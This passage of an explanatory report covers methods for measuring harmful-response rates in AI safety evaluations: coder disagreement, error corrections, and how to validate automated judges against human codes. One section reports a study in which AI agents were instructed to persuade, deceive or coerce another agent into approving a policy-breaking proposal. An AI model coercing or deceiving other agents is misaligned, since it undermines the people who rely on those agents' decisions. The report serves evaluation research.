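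Their design still shows a gap in ordinary adjudication. In the 100-response example, the adjudicator reads only the 37 responses the coders disagreed on, so she would miss any of the other 63 that all three coders had misjudged. The evaluators could add a random 20 of the 63 to her batch, without telling her which ones the coders had disagreed on.

### How coding errors distort a rate

Even small error rates can badly distort the harmful rate of a model that seldom misbehaves. If the true labels are known, sensitivity and specificity determine the reported rate:

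reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

- If 2% of responses are harmful, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%.
- If 40% are harmful, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 39%.

When 2% of responses are actually harmful, false alarms make up nearly three-quarters of the responses labelled harmful. When 40% are harmful, the missed harmful responses and the false alarms almost cancel out, so the measured rate is nearly right even though 7% of the labels are wrong.

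These errors also make safe models look more alike. If a second model's true rate is 4%, its reported rate is 8.4%. It produces harmful responses twice as often as the first model, but its reported rate is only 25% higher.

Evaluators who know the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated judges, but the arithmetic is the same for human coders.

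When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 0.94, the corrected rate is 0.8%, and if it is 0.96, the corrected rate is 3.1%. Estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless responses with trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the reported rate is zero, the formula can't give a positive estimate, however many harmful responses the coders missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that only independent human data can then put a limit on the true rate.

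Another method, prediction-powered inference, needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose ordinary coders label a whole suite and report a rate of 6.7%. A more careful panel then recodes a random sample, on which the ordinary coders' rate is 7.0% and the panel's is 2.5%. The evaluators subtract the 4.5-point gap from 6.7% and report 2.2%. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this method had less bias and gave more efficient confidence intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

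Both corrections need a trusted label for at least some responses, and an ambiguous response may not have one. Coder C's sensitivity in the 100-response example depends on the rule that defines the truth:

| Responses that count as truly harmful | Coder C's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Any coder said harmful | 18/55 = 33% |
| A majority said harmful | 18/25 = 72% |
| The Dawid–Skene estimate | 18/20 = 90% |
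| All three said harmful | 18/18 = 100% |

Coder C's codes are the same in every row. If there is no true label, sensitivity is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the codes, and a larger sample doesn't remove the need for that choice. Neither does the Dawid–Skene method, because it assumes that a true label exists but is unknown. The corrected rate therefore estimates what the chosen reference would give on the whole suite.

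### One label or many

The main argument for a single label is that someone has to act on it. A filter must block a response or let it through, and a developer needs to know whether a model has passed. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this approach prescriptive. The guidelines state one belief, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. If the stalking codebook says that any working method counts as harmful, a coder who marks one harmless because it is widely known has made an error, and there is little reason to keep that code as an opinion.

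The paper's alternative, the descriptive approach, treats the codes as a survey of what people believe, so disagreement is part of the result. If 40% of users would find a response offensive, a label of "not offensive" hides that. Majority labels may also represent some groups better than others. Oesterling and colleagues inferred the safety rules of different demographic groups and found that the rules fitted to majority labels were closer to those of the largest groups, which in their data included women and people with degrees. They suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules. In their method, however, added rules can only mark more texts as unsafe, so this would protect people who see more harm than the majority does but wouldn't help those who think the majority is too strict.

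A distribution also preserves mistakes, so evaluators need enough coders per item, and checks for slips, before they can read the shares as opinions.

In most safety evaluations, evaluators can save every code and still produce a single label by applying a cut-off that reflects how serious they consider each kind of error. The headline result should be the single label if the claim is that a model breaks a written policy, and the distribution of codes if the claim is about what people find harmful.

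### What to publish

Readers can recalculate a result under another rule only if the evaluators publish what went into it:

- Every coder's original code for every item, with anonymous coder labels, including items that the evaluators later dropped. Comparisons between people and automated judges also need these. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more closely with the majority label of three people than with the individual coders, so their agreement with a majority label isn't comparable with agreement between two people.
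- Agreement from the independent codes, before any discussion or adjudication.
- The adjudication records: who ruled, what the rulings were, and how many codes changed in each direction. Parikh published these along with the individual labels.
- The rule chosen in advance, and the harmful rate under the other plausible rules.
- Any sensitivity and specificity used in a correction, with their intervals and the reference labels behind them.

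For the 100 responses, the evaluators could report that 25% were harmful by majority vote, 18% if all three coders had to agree, and 55% if one coder's vote was enough.

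## Testing an automated judge against human codes

Evaluators test an automated judge by having it label items that people have already coded and counting the matches. Whether the match rate is good depends on how often human coders match each other. If a judge matches coder A on 88% of the responses in the stalking suite, where coders A and B matched each other on 90%, it does about as well as a second person would. On a suite where trained coders match on 98%, the same 88% would be poor.

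### Why human agreement isn't a ceiling

A judge's labels can change the size of a measured effect when they determine which runs are counted. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another, for example into approving a proposal that broke a policy. Language models graded each run for whether the first agent had tried the assigned method and followed its other instructions. Coercion raised the approval rate by 15.0 percentage points in the runs that passed these checks, but by only 5.7 points across all runs. Many agents didn't attempt coercion when told to, which may explain much of the gap, but the 15.0-point figure still depends on the graders recognising an attempt.

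Human coders could easily disagree about whether a message is a threat. Suppose an agent says that a rejection will delay a colleague's project. One coder might call this an ordinary argument and another might call it a threat. If coders often disagree about such messages, an automated grader's agreement with one of them is hard to interpret until the evaluators know how well the coders agree with each other.

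Agreement between coders isn't the most a judge can achieve, however. Suppose half the items in a suite are harmful, each coder gives the right code 85% of the time, and all errors are independent. A judge that is right 95% of the time would produce these results:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One coder with another coder | 74.5% |
| One coder with the majority of three others | 80.7% |
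| The judge with one coder | 81.5% |
| The judge with the majority of three coders | 89.5% |

The judge matches the majority far more often than two coders match each other, partly because the judge is more accurate than a single coder and partly because a majority is a more reliable reference than one person. The fair comparison is between 89.5% and 80.7%, since both use a majority of three.

In this example, two coders have a kappa of 0.49 with each other, and a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.70 with one coder, which is the square root of 0.49. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 would therefore exceed the coders' kappa and still make many mistakes. A judge could also exceed it by sharing the coders' misreadings.

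The choice of coder can matter as much as the choice of judge. Parikh compared the majority label of six language-model judges with each person's original codes on 50 transcripts. For warnings from models that held their position, kappa was 0.80 with one student, 0.38 with the other and 0.34 with Parikh himself. For models that gave way by conceding the point, it was 0.90 or 0.91 with all three. These figures are imprecise because the judges marked only 15 transcripts for warnings and 6 for conceding. Still, an evaluator with a single coder could have concluded that the judges recognised warnings well or badly, depending on the coder.

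### Leaving out one coder at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test that uses several coders and doesn't require a single reference label. Their alternative annotator test asks whether a judge could take the place of one of the people:

1. At least three people code the same items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The evaluators set aside one person, say coder A. For each item, they score how closely A's code matches the codes of the remaining people, and how closely the judge's label matches those same codes.
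3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as A, called the judge's advantage probability, and the share on which A did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether the judge's share is higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person, so a slightly worse one may still be worth using.
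5. They repeat this for every other coder, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The share of coders that the judge beats is its winning rate. It passes if the rate is at least one half.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other coders 12 times, A is closer 9 times, and they tie on 79. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 91% and A's is 88%. The judge's lead of 3 points has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so there is no good evidence that it is better than A. But with an allowance of 10 points, the judge is 13 points, or 2.8 standard errors, above the bar, so it counts as beating A. It would also clear the bar, at the usual 5% level and before the correction, if it were closer on 9 items and A on 10. A pass therefore means that the judge is unlikely to be much worse than a person, not that it is better. With only 30 items in the same proportions as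 the first case, the standard error would be 8.4 points and the judge would fail.

Parikh ran the test on the manner codes with an allowance of 10 points. A transcript can have several of these codes, so he scored each match by dividing the number of codes two people shared by the number that either had used. If one person marked "named feelings" and "warned" while another marked "warned" and "offered an alternative", the score would be 1/3.

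Four of the six machine coders passed against the original human codes, and each of the four beat all three people, with advantage probabilities from 0.72 to 0.81. None of the six passed alone against the adjudicated codes, although their majority label beat two of the three people. The machines' labels were the same in both tests, but adjudication had raised agreement among the people, so the machines had to match the human codes more closely to pass.

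Simple agreement between Parikh and the machines' majority on the warning code rose from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.87 after he adjudicated, although the same adjudication made the machines look worse on the other measure.

Comparing the judge with the original codes is the fairer test of whether a machine could replace one of these three coders, but its pass is a modest achievement because the coders agreed so poorly. Its failure against the adjudicated codes is harder to interpret because the higher agreement came largely from Parikh's rulings. A better test would be to revise the codebook using his rulings, then have people code new transcripts independently.

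### When more than one code is acceptable

The alternative annotator test uses the one code each person gave, even if that person found more than one code reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call having more than one reasonable code "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that evaluators should collect every answer that each person or automated judge finds reasonable, called a response set, and compare these sets.

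Suppose evaluators put the phone item to a large group of coders and run two judges on it many times.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Only "not harmful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses "harmful" if forced | Accepts "harmful" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

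Judge 1's ratings of which answers are reasonable match the coders' exactly. But when forced to choose, coders who accept both answers pick "harmful" half the time, while judge 1 always picks "not harmful". Judge 2 never rates both answers reasonable, but its forced choices match the coders' perfectly, so a test based on forced choices would select judge 2.

That could be the wrong judge if the developer wants to block any response that at least 60% of people could reasonably call harmful. The developer would then block this response based on either the coders' answers or judge 1's, but let it through based on judge 2's.

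Keeping the full distribution of forced choices doesn't solve the problem, because the same split can come from very different response sets. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, evaluators can recover the response sets from forced choices only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, evaluators could add a "maybe" option and tell coders to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

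The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. The preprint, which used eight models, gives details for a task on toxic comments. Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choices, although its decisions about toxicity were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

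The 31% loss is the largest the researchers found and isn't typical. The comparison also assumes that response sets are the right standard, which some evaluators won't accept. If a written policy settles the question, a coder who considers both answers reasonable may only need a reminder of the rule. Response sets are more useful when the policy leaves the question open, or when several developers will use the same judge and may want to treat doubtful items differently.

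### How the choice of items changes the score

A judge's score also depends on which items the evaluators give it. Suppose a judge gives the right label on 99% of clear items and 80% of borderline ones, and a tenth of the suite is borderline. It would score 97% on a random sample, 90% on a sample with equal numbers of each, and 80% on borderline items alone.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contained misleading additions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether responses fulfilled a dangerous request and, separately, whether they refused a harmless one. To make their check of the judge difficult, the researchers took two trained models with similar performance and randomly chose prompts on which the judge had rated the two models' responses differently. They then labelled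 the responses themselves.

| Question for the judge | Responses | Agreement (estimated 95% interval) | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the response fulfil a dangerous request? | 80 | 91% (83–96%) | 0.82 |
| Did the response refuse a harmless request? | 104 | 79% (70–86%) | 0.58 |

Choosing items this way lowers the score considerably. Suppose two models' responses deserve the same label on 900 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge labels 95% of all responses correctly, with independent errors. It will rate the two responses differently on about 86 of the 900 prompts, and one of its two labels must be wrong each time. It will also rate them differently on about 90 of the other 100 prompts, where both labels will nearly always be right. Its accuracy on the selected prompts would therefore be only 76%. The 79% in the table could come from a judge that is much more accurate on the whole suite.

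The researchers calculated kappa by assuming that chance agreement was 50%, which makes the result the same as PABAK. This assumption is usually questionable, but it may be correct here. If they labelled both responses to each chosen prompt, half of the judge's labels were "yes" by design, so chance agreement is exactly 50% however often the researchers said "yes". But this kappa applies only to the selected responses. On one of the jailbreak tests, the judge marked 2.9% of a trained model's responses as unsafe, so chance agreement on a random sample of those responses would be well above 50%.

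The lower figure for refusals may also reflect an ambiguous question. Some of the trained models' responses seemed to go along with a request but gave no useful information, and a coder could call this either a refusal or an answer. Irpan and colleagues do not report how well two people agree on the same responses, so there is no human figure to compare with the judge's. They also observed that models trained by one of their two methods gave such responses more often than those trained by the other. If the judge tends to misread these responses, its errors could favour one method over the other.

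### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both as written and with four kinds of jailbreak. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), and any rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four automated judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful by the human ratings.

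Many of the results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied between the six harm categories, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and varied more clearly between individual requests. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

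A different cut-off would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of prompt.

These figures apply only to responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful before any person saw them. The researchers filtered the responses this way because most were plain refusals, and coding thousands of those would have used up the budget. But the filter also removed most of the easy items. Suppose a judge is right on 55% of 600 flagged responses and 95% of 9,400 others. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but a study of the flagged responses alone would find an accuracy of 55%, close to chance.

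The flagged responses are still the right ones for checking reported jailbreak success rates, because those rates count the responses a judge called harmful. Checking only flagged responses can't show how many harmful ones the judge missed. Researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, so the correction can only lower the rate.

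That share is uncertain because the preprint's figures are inconsistent. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages reversed, because the preprint also reports that the number of responses fell with each step up the scale from 1 to 5, so levels 3 to 5 could contain at most 60% of them. If the counts are right, people rejected more than three-quarters of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, and the preprint's description of the data as "relatively balanced" is wrong.

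The researchers checked the human ratings only lightly. They rated 2,370 responses themselves, and paid workers who had passed a ten-example quiz rated the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels after reducing the scale to harmful or harmless. If each assignment was one response, the 95% interval is roughly 88% to 98%. The preprint doesn't report agreement between people who rated the same response independently, and it describes no check of the researchers' own ratings.

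Random mistakes at that rate wouldn't explain the results, since a perfect judge would still score about 95% against labels that were 5% wrong. A difference in definitions is a more serious possibility. Level 2 on the scale counts as harmless and includes responses that engage with the request but give incomplete information, while level 3 counts as harmful and includes responses with incomplete instructions. The line between harmless and harmful therefore falls among incomplete answers, the kind of response on which coders A and B disagreed. The raters also judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer would work. A judge that checks for usable instructions would disagree with them even if it read every response correctly.

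All four judges disagreed with the human coders on some of the same responses. On 971 responses, at most one judge matched the human label. If each judge had been right 53% to 57% of the time and erred independently, there would have been about 590 to 740 such responses. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another and consistently disagreed with the human coders. A majority vote among judges would not correct such errors.

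The researchers published the 971 responses as a stress test for future judges. But mistakes in the human labels would also collect among responses that nearly every judge got "wrong". If 5% of the 2,746 labels were mistaken, the roughly 137 mislabeled responses could make up as much as 14% of the stress test. A second person should code these responses, without seeing the first label, before anyone trains a judge on them.

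### Dropping the difficult items

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes an easier test set, ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the judges were most accurate. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% on all 100 according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a chart caption.

Part of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same human labels to select the requests and to measure the improvement. Requests had about 27 responses on average in the balanced data, so measured accuracy would vary between them even if they were all equally difficult. If true accuracy were 57% on every request, the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would still average about 62% to 66%, depending on how often the judges made the same mistakes. New responses to the 41 requests would give a fairer estimate.

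If the improvement is real, it would make comparisons between models much more sensitive. Suppose two models have true harmful rates of 10% and 30%. A judge that correctly labels 57% of harmful responses and 57% of harmless ones would report rates of 44% and 47%, a difference that most studies would miss. A judge that correctly labels 70% of each would report 34% and 42%. Evaluators who need to track a model through many versions and have no money for human coding could reasonably prefer the smaller set.

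They would no longer be measuring the same thing, though. Here are two invented models tested on the 41 easy requests and the 59 others:

| | Harmful on the 41 easy requests | Harmful on the 59 others | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 40% | 26% |
| Model Y | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Model X looks safer on the easy requests alone, so a developer who chose on that basis would pick the model that produces almost three times as much harmful output. According to the preprint, evaluations may already favour the harms that judges classify easily, and a set of requests chosen for high judge accuracy would strengthen that tendency.

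An item can be difficult for judges without being ambiguous. ReliableBench drops requests on which judges disagreed with the human labels, whether or not people would disagree with each other. If trained coders nearly always agree about responses to a request, there is nothing wrong with the request, and the evaluators need a better judge or more human coding. If the coders also disagree, the codebook may need another rule. Some items will remain ambiguous even with better rules, and a suite about stalking or self-harm that excludes them may leave out the responses the developer most needs to know about.

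Evaluators can keep the coverage and most of the reliability by having the judge label the clear responses and people code a sample of the difficult ones. Suppose a suite has 800 clear responses and 200 difficult ones. The judge labels 4% of the clear responses harmful, and people code a random 60 of the difficult ones and find 30% harmful. The estimated overall rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%, and coding only 60 of the difficult responses adds a standard error of about one percentage point. Reporting the 4% and the 30% separately would also show readers how much of the result depends on the difficult responses.

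The evaluators have to decide which responses are difficult before they see the harmful rates. Checking where two or three automated judges disagree is an easy way to find difficult responses, but it would miss those on which the judges agree and are wrong. Human coders should therefore also code a random sample of the responses that seem clear.
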